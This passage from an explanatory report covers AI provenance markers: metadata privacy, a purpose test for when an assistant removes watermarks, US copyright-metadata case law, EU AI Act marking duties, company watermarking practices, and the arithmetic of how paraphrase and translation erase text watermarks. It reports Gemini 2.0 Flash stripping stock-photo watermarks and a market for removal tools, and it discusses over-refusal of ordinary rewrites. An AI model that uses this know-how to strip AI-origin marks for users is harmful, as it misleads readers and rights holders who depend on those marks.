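Much of the dispute comes from treating a person's identity and the involvement of AI as one marker. The Code encourages companies to separate the two. Its guidance, as quoted by IPTC, is that the richer, optional metadata should leave out privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, companies must follow data protection law and are encouraged to store it separately from the AI-transparency metadata. IPTC interprets this separate location as CAWG's entries.

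The separation is voluntary because it is only "encouraged". During drafting, WITNESS asked for explicit privacy guidance in the basic metadata measure itself. It argued that people still disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, so companies relying on general data protection law would handle it inconsistently.

Keeping a name in a separate part of the record lets software delete it and keep the rest, which C2PA's redaction procedure allows. Separation alone doesn't hide the name. The filmmaker's name was already in a CAWG extension, and anyone who inspected the file could read it. A user could ask an assistant to remove her name and location but leave the record of how she made the clip, and readers would lose little that they need.

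This separation would answer most of the privacy argument. It would not help the organisation in the conflict zone, because without the signature that exposed it, the record would no longer be trustworthy. Sometimes the use of AI is itself private. An employee with dyslexia who hasn't told her employer may not want her reports to reveal that she uses a writing tool. The separation also doesn't answer the fairness argument, since Masnick's complaint wasn't about names.

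The user's claim to decide also depends on whether the marker helps or hurts their credibility. If the human rights organisation strips a camera's credential from its footage, it loses evidence in its own favour, and investigators may find the footage harder to verify. But the organisation bears much of that loss and is well placed to judge whether its staff's safety matters more. Someone who strips the AI mark from a realistic fake gains credibility, and the people it fools are harmed. Users therefore have a strong claim to decide about their own identity and camera records, but a much weaker one about marks of AI origin on content that others might take for real.

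### Markers that belong to somebody else

The authority argument does not give users the right to remove other people's markers. TechBriefly reported on this problem in March 2025, when people were using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to erase watermarks from images. The rival models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused such requests, and Claude's refusal described removal as "unethical and potentially illegal".

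TechBriefly says that US copyright law, with rare exceptions, forbids removing a watermark without the owner's permission. The statute is somewhat narrower. It covers intentional removal by someone who knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal infringement. A model that refused to remove a mark only because it was present would therefore be stricter than the law.

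The model usually can't check who owns a picture, since anyone can upload anything, but the kind of marker is a clue. A Gemini sparkle is often on something the user made. A stock agency's overlay is normally on a preview, and paying customers get a copy without it, so a request to remove the overlay suggests that the user hasn't paid. An agency employee is an exception, but probably has access to the clean original. Taking the user's word is therefore a poor default for stock agency overlays, because the agency may lose a sale if the model wrongly helps someone, whereas an employee it wrongly refuses loses only a few minutes.

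Identity data raises a different problem, because the person it identifies may not be the user. In the case of the flood picture, the newspaper editor is talking to the assistant, but the name and location in the credential concern the photographer. Letting the user decide would allow the editor to leave her name in the file against her wishes if she is in danger, or to delete it if she wants credit. If applied consistently, the privacy argument implies that the photographer should decide, but the assistant can't ask her. It could at least tell the editor that the file contains someone else's details before passing them on or deleting them.

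## The case for refusing only when the aim is to hide origin

A newspaper editor who wants a Spanish caption and a freelancer who wants to pass off AI text as his own may send an assistant nearly the same request. Supporters of a purpose test think the assistant should treat them differently when it can tell them apart. It should make ordinary edits even if doing so removes a marker, and decline when the user wants to deceive someone or use another person's work without permission.

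Supporters object to hiding content's origin from someone who would rely on it and lose out by not knowing, such as a picture agency that would have charged a fee or a client who paid for human writing. They don't object when a documentary filmmaker takes her name out of a clip, which also hides its origin, because she has good reason to.

### Three questions and six requests

Under this test, the assistant's decision depends on whose marker it is, what the user says or shows about why they want it removed, and whom the removal would mislead.

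The assistant starts out willing to remove a marker that belongs to the user. If the marker belongs to someone else, the assistant needs some reason to think the owner would agree or wouldn't be harmed. It can infer the user's purpose from the wording of the request, the rest of the conversation and the content itself. For example, pasting in a client's ban on AI text and then asking for a rewrite suggests that the user wants to hide the text's origin, even if they don't say so. Asking whom the removal would mislead matters most for marks such as an "AI-generated" badge, which nobody signed and which exists for the viewer's benefit.

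The assistant refuses only when the answers together point to deception or infringement. The table applies the test to six requests.

| Request | Whose marker | Likely purpose | Whom the removal might mislead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a watermarked article | An AI company's watermark, an author's byline | To read or publish it in another language | Nobody, if the byline stays | Translate and keep the byline |
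| "Make this sound human" | An AI company's watermark | Unclear, often style | Perhaps a client or teacher | Help, unless the user reveals a plan to deceive |
| Clear an agency's overlay from an unlicensed photo | The agency's | To avoid paying | Anyone who takes the photo for a licensed copy | Decline |
| Remove an AI badge from one's own picture | An AI company's badge on the user's picture | Appearance | Viewers, if the picture looks real | Help, unless it could pass for a real event or the law requires the badge |
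| Delete GPS data | The user's or the photographer's | Privacy | Rarely anyone | Help |
| Drop credentials to shrink a file | Whoever signed the file | A smaller file | Readers who might have checked | Shrink the file another way if possible |

"Make this sound human" is the hardest request to interpret, because the user may want to hide the text's origin or may simply find the prose stiff. The assistant does better to help by default. If the user adds that a teacher must not find out AI wrote the text, the assistant could decline the rewrite and offer to help write a disclosure. Asking every user for a reason would annoy those who only want better prose, and those hiding the text's origin would soon learn what to answer.

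For the AI badge, the test is stricter than Google's setting, which lets users leave the sparkle off any picture. An assistant applying the test would remove the badge from a cartoon but hesitate to remove it from a realistic picture of a flooded street.

A photo's GPS coordinates can show where somebody lives or where the photographer was standing. Deleting them misleads people only in unusual cases, such as when a user sends an insurer a picture of someone else's flooded house.

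The request to shrink a file shows a weakness in judging by purpose alone. The user isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a pure purpose test would allow the credential to be removed, and readers would lose as much as if a forger had removed it. The assistant should therefore keep the credential where it can and tell the user when it can't. Companies that signed the EU Code have less freedom here anyway, because of Measure 1.2.

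### Intent and knowledge in section 1202(b)

US law has used a similar test since 1998, when the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added section 1202 to the Copyright Act. The section protects *copyright management information*, which under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, its copyright notice, its terms of use, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of these.

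Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information without authority from the copyright owner or the law, if the person knows that this will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. In a civil case, having reasonable grounds to know is enough. Distributing works from which someone else removed the information is also unlawful if the distributor knows about the removal and meets the same condition about infringement. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 in statutory damages per violation, and can reduce the award for violators who had no reason to believe they were breaking the law.

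The link to infringement was deliberate. The section implements a 1996 treaty. Judge Berzon (2018) recounts in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* that an early draft banned any knowing removal without authority. Delegates asked for a connection to an infringing purpose, and the final text included one. The head of the US Copyright Office later told Congress that section 1202's provisions "do not apply to those who act innocently".

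*Stevens v. CoreLogic* resembles the request to shrink a file. Two photographers took pictures of houses for estate agents, who uploaded them through CoreLogic's software. The software made smaller copies, using ready-made code that could not preserve the metadata. The photographers argued that this removed a way of spotting infringing copies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them because they had no evidence that infringement was likely to follow. One of them testified that he hadn't realised he could get metadata from a picture on the internet. An agency that regularly uses metadata to track its pictures would presumably have a better case.

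The Eleventh Circuit reached a similar result in 2022, even though the photographer had found infringing copies online. Rather than the infringers, he sued the company whose software had allegedly dropped his metadata while preparing hotel photographs for travel sites (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc*, 2022). Dorsey & Whitney's *Copyrights, Metadata, and the “Double-Scienter Requirement” in the Eleventh Circuit* (2022) explains that a defendant must know both that the information is gone and that its removal would probably lead to infringement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the photographer's appeal (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit*, 2023). In *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) summarizes such cases as holding that stripping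 metadata from photos isn't actionable, even though the metadata sometimes contains protected information.

An AI company whose software drops credentials by accident therefore faces little risk of liability under section 1202(b). The risk is greater if a user writes "I haven't paid for this, take the logo off" and the company's model removes it. That message gives a reason to expect infringement, which the photographers in *Stevens* couldn't show. Courts would still have to decide whether a company counts as knowing what users write to its model. *Stevens* left open the related question of whether a software developer can be liable for what other people do with its program.

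Section 1202 probably doesn't cover most marks of AI origin. An AI badge names neither an author nor an owner, and Anthropic's text watermark doesn't identify anyone. A credential that names the photographer fits the definition of copyright management information much better. The agency's watermark on the flood picture might count because it links to such a record, but the Fifth Circuit (2026) held in August that a web address can count only if it clearly conveys what the statute requires.

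The purpose test also goes beyond the law because it covers deception without infringement. Someone who takes the AI badge off their own fake photograph of a flood may infringe nobody's copyright. Section 1202(b)(1) depends on infringement, and the Northern District of California dismissed a claim that authors brought under it against Meta for that reason. The court had already found that Meta's copying was fair use, so removing copyright information could not have assisted any infringement.

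### Altered copies and translations

Editing usually changes a work as well as its markers, and for a time this looked like a possible defence. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without their names or licence terms. The trial court dismissed their section 1202(b) claims because it required the copy without this information to be identical to the original. Sinatra (2024) calls this an identicality requirement in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*.

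Publishers worried that the requirement would let people escape the law by making a few changes to a text. The News/Media Alliance urged the appeals court to reject it. STM, an association of scholarly publishers, argued that it conflicted with both the statute and international treaties.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for GitHub in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026) wrote that the programmers' own allegations showed Copilot creating new works that had never contained copyright management information, not removing it from copies of existing ones. In March, Bersh (2026) had read the provision at issue more broadly in *Beyond Infringement*, describing it as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its management information too. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision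 in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as stopping the expansion of a narrow provision.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported GitHub, acknowledges in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the decision gives substantially similar works no automatic immunity. Similarities can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information.

This matters more for an editing assistant than for Copilot. The complaint described Copilot as predicting code from patterns in its training data, whereas an editing assistant works on the copy the user uploaded, with the name or notice attached. If it returns a stock photograph without the agency's overlay, that looks like removal from an existing copy, even if it also brightened the sky.

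Translation is less clear. The assistant writes every word anew, so a user could argue that the Spanish article never had a byline. The author could answer that the assistant read the byline and left it out. *Doe v. GitHub* doesn't clearly favour either side. Keeping the byline avoids the problem and adds only one line.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, has long treated editing more leniently than creation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised an earlier edition that let models transform sensitive personal data or hazardous information supplied by the user, though it restricted producing such content. The same edition told models to obey the law and respect creators. The leniency concerned dangerous content rather than provenance markers, but it rests on a similar idea, that a model adds less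 harm by reworking what the user already has. That idea doesn't apply as well to removing a watermark from a stock photo, because the user didn't already have a clean copy.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, and "others" would include agencies and readers. The company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, according to its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, which favours making the edit, but harm minimisation and honesty favour refusing to help with a deception.

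Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to the purpose test. It describes a good professional as someone who doesn't deceive third parties on behalf of the people they work for. Claude is also meant to care about creators' rights while recognising that most uses of existing works are legitimate. These principles would let Claude translate an article but count against removing a visible watermark from a photo the user hasn't paid for.

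### Gemini and the stock photographs

In March 2025, people used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to erase watermarks from pictures, including some from Getty Images, as Sherrer reported in *Google’s Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* (2025). The model was free, but Google offered it only through its developer tools and labelled it experimental and "not for production use". It sometimes struggled with very large or transparent marks.

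TechRadar's *Worryingly, Google Gemini’s new AI image generation features...* describes a test in which Gemini easily removed a watermark showing who owned a picture, with slight damage to the image. Gemini also added its own logo in a corner, showing that its software had altered the picture.

Imagen 3, the model that then made pictures for Google's own consumer app, also refused, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had. One Google product refused and another complied in the same week, which suggests that they differed in safeguards, not ability. Claude's refusal is weaker evidence, since Claude couldn't edit images anyway. Google put the responsibility on users, responding that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service and that it was monitoring the experimental release.

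Newer models have since replaced all of these, and little has been published about how they handle the same request. The 2025 refusals also don't show that any model based its decision on the purpose of the edit. A model that refuses to remove a Getty watermark might also refuse to remove a small business's logo from its own brochure. Testers would need to try both requests to find out whether a model responds to the purpose or only to the word "watermark".

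### Users who keep quiet about their purpose

The freelancer can get around the purpose test by not mentioning his client's ban. The model then does his rewrite but refuses a more candid user with the same plan. This is a serious problem for any test that relies mainly on what users say.

Supporters can reply that users' admissions are more reliable than their assurances. A user has little reason to write "I haven't paid for this photo" if it isn't true, but might lie about owning the photo. The assistant can therefore believe an admission and rely on an assurance only when a lie would do little harm.

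The type of marker is also evidence of the user's aim. Berzon cites a legal handbook that advises photographers to put their names on the face of the image, because editing over a visible mark looks more intentional than losing metadata. She also notes an earlier case in which a court held a defendant liable for cropping out a photographer's printed credit. Even without an explanation from the user, a request to remove an agency's watermark is much better evidence of purpose than a request to resize a file, which reveals almost nothing.

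Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to remove a stock agency's watermark from a picture, and 50 of them have a right to the clean version. Refusing everyone inconveniences those 50, most of whom can download a clean copy. Now suppose 1,000 people ask it to make a text sound human, and 50 of them plan to deceive somebody. Refusing everyone denies ordinary writing help to 950 people to hinder 50. These numbers are invented, but the assistant needs only rough estimates to treat the two requests differently. Supporters of the test have to accept that the assistant will still help some people who don't reveal that they plan to deceive.

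### Removal tools and what a refusal still achieves

Critics also argue that refusing is pointless because users can go elsewhere. A market in removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic starting to watermark Claude's text in August 2026. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described new web tools, established services for evading AI detection, and a project on the code-sharing site GitHub with more than 4,500 stars, which users give to projects that interest them. Six days later, *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the most popular tool had passed 14,000 stars. US search interest in "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week.

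Stars measure interest in a tool, not whether it works. Guillaume Meyer, the Paris entrepreneur who made the most popular one, built its first version in about five hours and doesn't guarantee that it removes the watermark. SC Media noted that nobody could verify the sellers' claims because Anthropic had not released its detection method. At the time, some developers, including Meyer, admitted that their tools could not yet handle the pattern in the word choices. Anthropic has since opened a detector to selected organisations, but most buyers still can't check whether the tools worked.

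Visible marks are much easier to remove. When OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a logo on every clip, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three removal sites, and all three worked. The futility argument is therefore strong for simple visible marks but unproven for text watermarks. A user who leaves an assistant for one of the text tools may get clumsier prose that still contains the watermark.

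Some people want these tools for reasons other than deception. Meyer told Business Insider he was "all for content attribution" but, like Masnick, objected to a mark that doesn't reflect how much Claude contributed. A user who wants the mark off an essay for that reason, and who would readily tell a reader how Claude had helped, isn't trying to mislead anyone, so the assistant has no reason to refuse under the purpose test.

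When the purpose is plainly bad, refusing is useful even if other tools exist. It keeps the company from carrying out the infringement itself, with the legal risk that would bring. It also deters people who would have used the nearest tool but won't look for another. TechRadar pointed out in 2025 that free watermark removers were nothing new, but was alarmed at how well Gemini removed watermarks. A widely used assistant that does this well and for free makes infringement easier than a collection of doubtful websites does. When the assistant refuses, it can also suggest a licence or a free alternative, which some users will accept.

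For text watermarks, an explanation may be more effective than a refusal. The assistant can't detect the watermark, so it can't truthfully promise to remove it. It can tell the user this and add that its own rewrite may carry a new watermark.

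## The case for marking the new output instead

A rewrite can destroy a watermark that the assistant never detected, even if the model was told to preserve watermarks. Supporters of re-marking, or putting a new marker on edited output, conclude that keeping the old marker shouldn't depend on the model. The company that runs the assistant controls the assistant's output and holds the key to its own watermark, so it can mark every translation, paraphrase and cropped picture, whether or not the input carried a marker.

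This argument is strongest for text. Suppose the newspaper editor also asks Claude to translate the agency's 600-word English article about the flood, which ChatGPT drafted, into Spanish. Claude's software lacks the key to OpenAI's watermark, and couldn't carry the watermark's pattern into Spanish even with the key. Claude therefore couldn't follow a rule to preserve that watermark, but Anthropic could follow a rule to add its own, because it already does so.

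Re-marking also removes the need to guess why a user wants a rewrite. A freelancer who wants to disguise AI text and a copy-editor who dislikes stiff prose both get a rewrite with a new watermark. The company can check a sample of its output with its own detector, which is easier than checking whether its model judged thousands of users' intentions correctly.

### What the AI Act requires for edited content

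EU law largely takes this approach. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

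The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) interpret this duty as covering existing content that an AI system alters as well as content it creates from nothing. On this reading, the duty applies whether a person or a machine made the original, and whether or not the result mixes human and AI material. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

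The Commission requires very little information in the mark. Providers don't have to keep "a full provenance chain" showing where content came from and how it changed. The mark concerns how somebody made the content, and the Commission says providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A new mark that met the legal minimum would therefore show that an AI system had generated or altered the flood picture, but it wouldn't identify the photographer or her camera.

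The Code of Practice, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires the companies that signed it to mark images, audio, video and text in document files with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the threshold may fall as the technology improves.

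### Which everyday edits need a mark

Article 50(2) has two exceptions for editing. One covers systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing", which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The other covers systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A general-purpose assistant can qualify for both because the Commission applies them to each edit. Claude might have to mark a summary it writes for the editor but not its corrections to her spelling.

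The table compares the Commission's own examples with what Anthropic's marking does in practice.

| Edit | Under the guidelines | What Anthropic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar and spelling | Exempt | A watermark in the corrections, often too little to detect |
| Translate a text | Exempt | A watermark throughout |
| Summarise a text | Needs a mark | A watermark throughout, though a short summary may not show it |
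| Paraphrase with changes to style, structure and meaning | Needs a mark | A watermark throughout |
| Convert a file's format or crop a picture slightly | Exempt | A Content Credential on supported file types |
| Remove a person from a picture so that its meaning changes | Needs a mark | A Content Credential on supported file types |

The Spanish caption and square picture that the editor originally requested probably need no mark. Translation and minor cropping are exempt, and the European Commission also lists image captions among the short outputs that fall outside Article 50(2). A mark could be needed if the crop cut out something important, such as a row of sandbags showing that the town had prepared for the flood.

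"Make this sound human" is harder to classify. The Commission exempts "minor stylistic polishing", and its example of a paraphrase that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning. Its general definition is stricter, since a material change to meaning, style *or* intent is enough to go beyond standard editing. A rewrite that keeps every fact but replaces the tone throughout goes beyond standard editing under that definition but doesn't quite match the example, so a cautious provider would mark it.

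The Commission exempts "AI-generated translations of text", whether a person or a model wrote the original. This exemption fits the legal test because a good translation keeps the meaning, but it is poorly suited to how watermarks work. If Claude's output carried no watermark, the ChatGPT article would probably lose its old mark in translation and gain no new one, without anyone breaking Article 50(2).

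Supporters of re-marking can therefore argue that companies should mark more than the law requires. The exemption removes the duty to mark translations but doesn't forbid marking them. Marking them would disadvantage people who write their own text in one language and publish it in another.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark text

Anthropic comes closest to marking everything. It lists 19 models that support text watermarks, from the old Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, its newest general-access model. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when developers change certain settings. The marking applies worldwide and covers the Claude apps, Claude Code, Cowork, Tag, the developer API, and Claude models accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services.

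When Claude creates a file of a supported type, such as a PNG or JPEG image, the file gets a Content Credential. The credential records that Claude made or processed the file, and anyone can check it with a free public tool. Files get credentials only on platforms that offer Claude's file features. Anthropic lists its own apps and developer platform and the versions of Claude offered through Amazon and Microsoft, but not Google Cloud.

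Anthropic applies the text watermark at the model level, regardless of the user's task. To use the translation exemption, it would have to distinguish translation from other tasks, which Masnick conceded is difficult.

OpenAI marks much less text, since only ChatGPT users in the EU get its watermark, textGrain, by default. OpenAI says coverage through Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model. Rijo reported in October that OpenAI had not disclosed its criteria for which ChatGPT texts are eligible for marking, so it is unclear whether translations always qualify.

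This regional limit matters because re-marking keeps a sign of AI involvement on a text only if the last tool to rewrite it also adds a mark. If a freelancer in London pastes a Claude-marked essay into ChatGPT and asks for a thorough rewrite, Claude's watermark will probably disappear and OpenAI won't add its own. A freelancer in Lisbon who makes the same request should get a text with OpenAI's mark.

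Google's position on watermarking Gemini text was confusing for several months. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small EU-based game asked whether Gemini's text carried a watermark when developers used it in their own products. A Google representative said it didn't and that Google had no plans to add one. In August the representative posted a correction saying that the text did carry Google's SynthID watermark, including text from two of Google's own developer tools. A later staff reply said that Google doesn't publish the dates when it turned on marking for each model.

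The question matters legally for small companies. The Commission lets a business that builds on somebody else's model rely on that model's marking, but people exposed to the content must also be able to detect the mark. Google told the forum that no public or self-service tool can check text from its hosted models. Another developer in the thread, who runs a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, can therefore send customers watermarked text but cannot show a regulator the watermark.

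Even where a detector exists, it doesn't always find a fresh mark. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The Code's marking duty begins at 200 tokens, a length at which the detector missed about one in five marked passages before anyone had edited them.

Detection rates also vary by language. OpenAI tested all 24 official EU languages at the same 1% setting and detected 69.0% of the Spanish samples, the best result, but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. The company could raise the rates for the weaker languages by strengthening the watermark. Still, a Romanian translation of the flood article might carry a new mark that the detector would probably miss.

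### What a new mark leaves out

Re-marking loses the least information when the original was AI-generated and the reader only wants to know whether AI was involved. If Claude's watermark replaces ChatGPT's on the flood article, the reader can still tell that it was. But OpenAI's detector will probably find nothing in the Spanish version. A researcher counting how many news articles began in ChatGPT would miss this one, and a fact-checker tracing an invented quotation would start with the wrong company.

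The loss is greater when a person made the original. Masnick objected on the writer's behalf, but readers lose too, because marking translations makes the watermark less informative about everything else. Suppose a Spanish news site publishes 100 articles from Claude in a month, 80 translated from reporters' English and 20 composed by Claude. A perfect detector would flag all 100, so a flagged article would have only a one-in-five chance of being Claude's own composition. If Anthropic used the exemption, the detector would flag only those 20. The same effect would appear at any site that translates more than it generates.

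For the flood picture, a new mark could be worse than none. The camera's credential was evidence that a photographer took the picture. If the software drops that credential during the crop and attaches only Claude's, a reader who checks the file will see that an AI tool handled the picture. They might reasonably suspect that AI generated the water, even though Claude only cropped the image.

Companies could include more detail in the new mark. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to record the AI system's name, the company, the time and the type of edit, such as "object removal", in the file's metadata. A credential showing that the only edit was a crop would be much less alarming. The Code also lets detection services report how much of the content AI changed, or where. All of this is optional, and free-form text can't carry metadata.

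A company can add a new mark to a file without removing the old one. Signatories to the Code must try to keep existing metadata anyway, so their software should return the cropped picture with both the camera's record and Claude's. Re-marking is a poor substitute for preserving file metadata, but a reasonable one for preserving text watermarks, which the assistant can't keep.

Marking everything may also drive some users away. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that some people had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, including a software engineer who asked why a customer outside the EU should have marked work. Analysts at the research firm Gartner expected some employees to turn to tools their employers hadn't approved. T J Thomson, a digital media researcher at RMIT University, doubted that ordinary users would change their habits at this stage,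 but thought that technically skilled ones might choose models without watermarks. If he is right, re-marking will mostly label the work of people who have little reason to hide their use of AI.

### Whether shared detection would help

Thomson told Information Age that until tools work across platforms, checking will remain "a piecemeal and fraught activity". To change that, the Code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors interoperable, through query routing, signposts or a shared detector. The European Commission regards separate company detectors as temporary and eventually wants a standard detector that works for every provider and runs on the user's own device.

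Some of the groundwork for marking new output exists. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google has worked on SynthID with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic explains that Claude's text watermark is also a version of Google's published method. But companies that share a method still have separate keys. Google is still developing text detection for its cloud customers, and it gave no release date in its forum reply.

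Shared detection would let people look for a watermark without knowing which company to ask. If the cropped flood picture still carried watermarks from two companies, one query could find both. It would also help the researcher studying ChatGPT's articles, as long as nobody had translated or thoroughly rewritten them. But shared detection can't recover a mark that an edit has destroyed, so a query about the Spanish article would return only Claude's watermark, no matter how many detectors it checked.

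Running the shared detector before the edit would be more useful. Anthropic's software could check the English article, find OpenAI's watermark, and record the finding in the Spanish translation's credential. Readers would then learn that one company's model had probably processed the text before another's translated it. This would recover much of the information that re-marking loses when text passes between AI companies, but the Code doesn't require it.

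Running detectors on the source text and recording the finding would also have drawbacks. With query routing, Anthropic might have to send every article a user uploads to its competitors' detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues require detection services to use submitted content only for detection, apart from narrow purposes such as security, and to delete it immediately afterwards. A lawyer translating a confidential contract might still object. It is also unclear whether a rival's translation software would count among the verified experts who can use the restricted text detectors. If the user pasted the article into a chat window and copied the translation out, there would be no file in which to record the finding.

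The check wouldn't help a reporter who wrote her own article in English and had Claude translate it into Spanish. Her text carried no watermark, so the shared detector would find no information about her to carry over to the translation. Her byline is the only marker from which Spanish readers could learn who wrote the article.

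## Whether watermarks survive paraphrase, translation and image editing

Whether a watermark survives editing depends on how it was embedded. For text, arithmetic simple enough to do by hand explains most of what researchers have measured. Image watermarks are harder to analyze, partly because outsiders can learn less from the detectors.

### How software writes and detects a green-list watermark

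A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that changes this draw:

1. The software uses the token it has just written, together with a secret key, to seed a random number generator.
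2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token as usual, but green tokens now come up more often.

The lists change at every step, so no word is always green and a reader has no pattern to notice. For example, after "cold and", "overcast" might be green and "grey" red, while after "damp and" it might be the other way round.

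The bonus matters only when the model has several plausible next words. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", whichever list it is on, so predictable passages carry little of the watermark. For the same reason, Anthropic says code generally carries less of Claude's watermark than some other kinds of text.

The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

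z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens scored, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is how many standard deviations G is above γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should pass only about 3 times in 100,000.

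In one test, OPT-1.3B wrote 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green. They contained 159.5 green tokens on average, against the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of the passages passed the detection threshold.

Suppose for simplicity that every word is one token, half the vocabulary is green, and 75% of the words in a marked text are green. A 400-word article then has 300 green words. Chance would give 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so z is 10.

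If an edit leaves 40% of the scored positions intact, those 160 positions still have 120 green words. Half of the other 240 are green by chance, which adds another 120. The total is 240, and z falls to 4.

| Length | Positions intact | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 100% | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| 400 words | 40% | 240 | 200 | 4 |
| 400 words | 10% | 210 | 200 | 1 |
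| 100 words | 40% | 60 | 50 | 2 |

These z-scores are averages, so at an average of 4 the detector would miss about half of the edited articles, because they would score below the threshold. At an average of 1, it would miss nearly all of them.

In this example, z equals half the share of intact positions multiplied by the square root of the length. A text with 40% of its positions intact therefore needs about 400 words to reach a z of 4, and one with 10% intact needs about 6,400. If the agency's caption for the flood picture is 30 words long, its z is only about 2.7, already below 4 before the newspaper editor changes anything.

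### Why one changed word spoils several positions

Suppose the editor changes "flooded" to "submerged". The detector now checks "submerged" against a list that played no part in choosing it, so it is green only by chance. The next word is unchanged, but its list now depends on "submerged" instead of "flooded", so it too is green only by chance.

Many watermarks depend on more than one preceding token at each position. The version of SynthID-Text that Google DeepMind published uses the previous four, so changing one token can disrupt the watermark at five positions. The watermark survives at a position only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random throughout a text, about 59% of positions survive (0.9⁵).

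| Words changed | Positions intact, one-word window | Positions intact, four-word window |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% |

With a four-word window, changing about one word in six leaves 40% of positions intact, which would lower the 400-word article's z-score to 4.

Where the changes fall also matters. Rewriting one block of 40 words in the article spoils about 44 positions, whereas 40 single changes spread across it could spoil 200. Cutting a paragraph spoils only the first few words after the cut, because the lists depend on neighbouring words and not on a word's place in the document. The cut also shortens the text, which lowers z a little.

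Shorter windows survive edits better, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* notes, but they make it easier for outsiders to work out the pattern from published text. A designer could drop the window and use the same green list everywhere. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes that design as highly robust to edits but vulnerable to reverse engineering.

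An experiment with a one-word window roughly matched this arithmetic. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) adapted the green-list method to models that can write tokens in any order. In passages averaging 275 tokens, its detector found more than 99% of unedited watermarks while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. Detection stayed strong until about 30% of the words had been deleted or replaced, which would leave roughly half the positions intact. OpenAI's deployed watermark seems more fragile. Rijo reported that detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

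Full translation is the extreme case because it replaces almost every word. In the Spanish version of the flood article, even a place name that stays the same has different words before it. About half of the Spanish words would be green, as in any unmarked text, so z would be close to zero. A longer article would not help, because no watermarked positions survive.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

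Anthropic bases Claude's watermark on SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. SynthID-Text doesn't add a bonus to any word. It holds a small knockout tournament for each token:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with the secret key to produce a seed.
2. The seed sets several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
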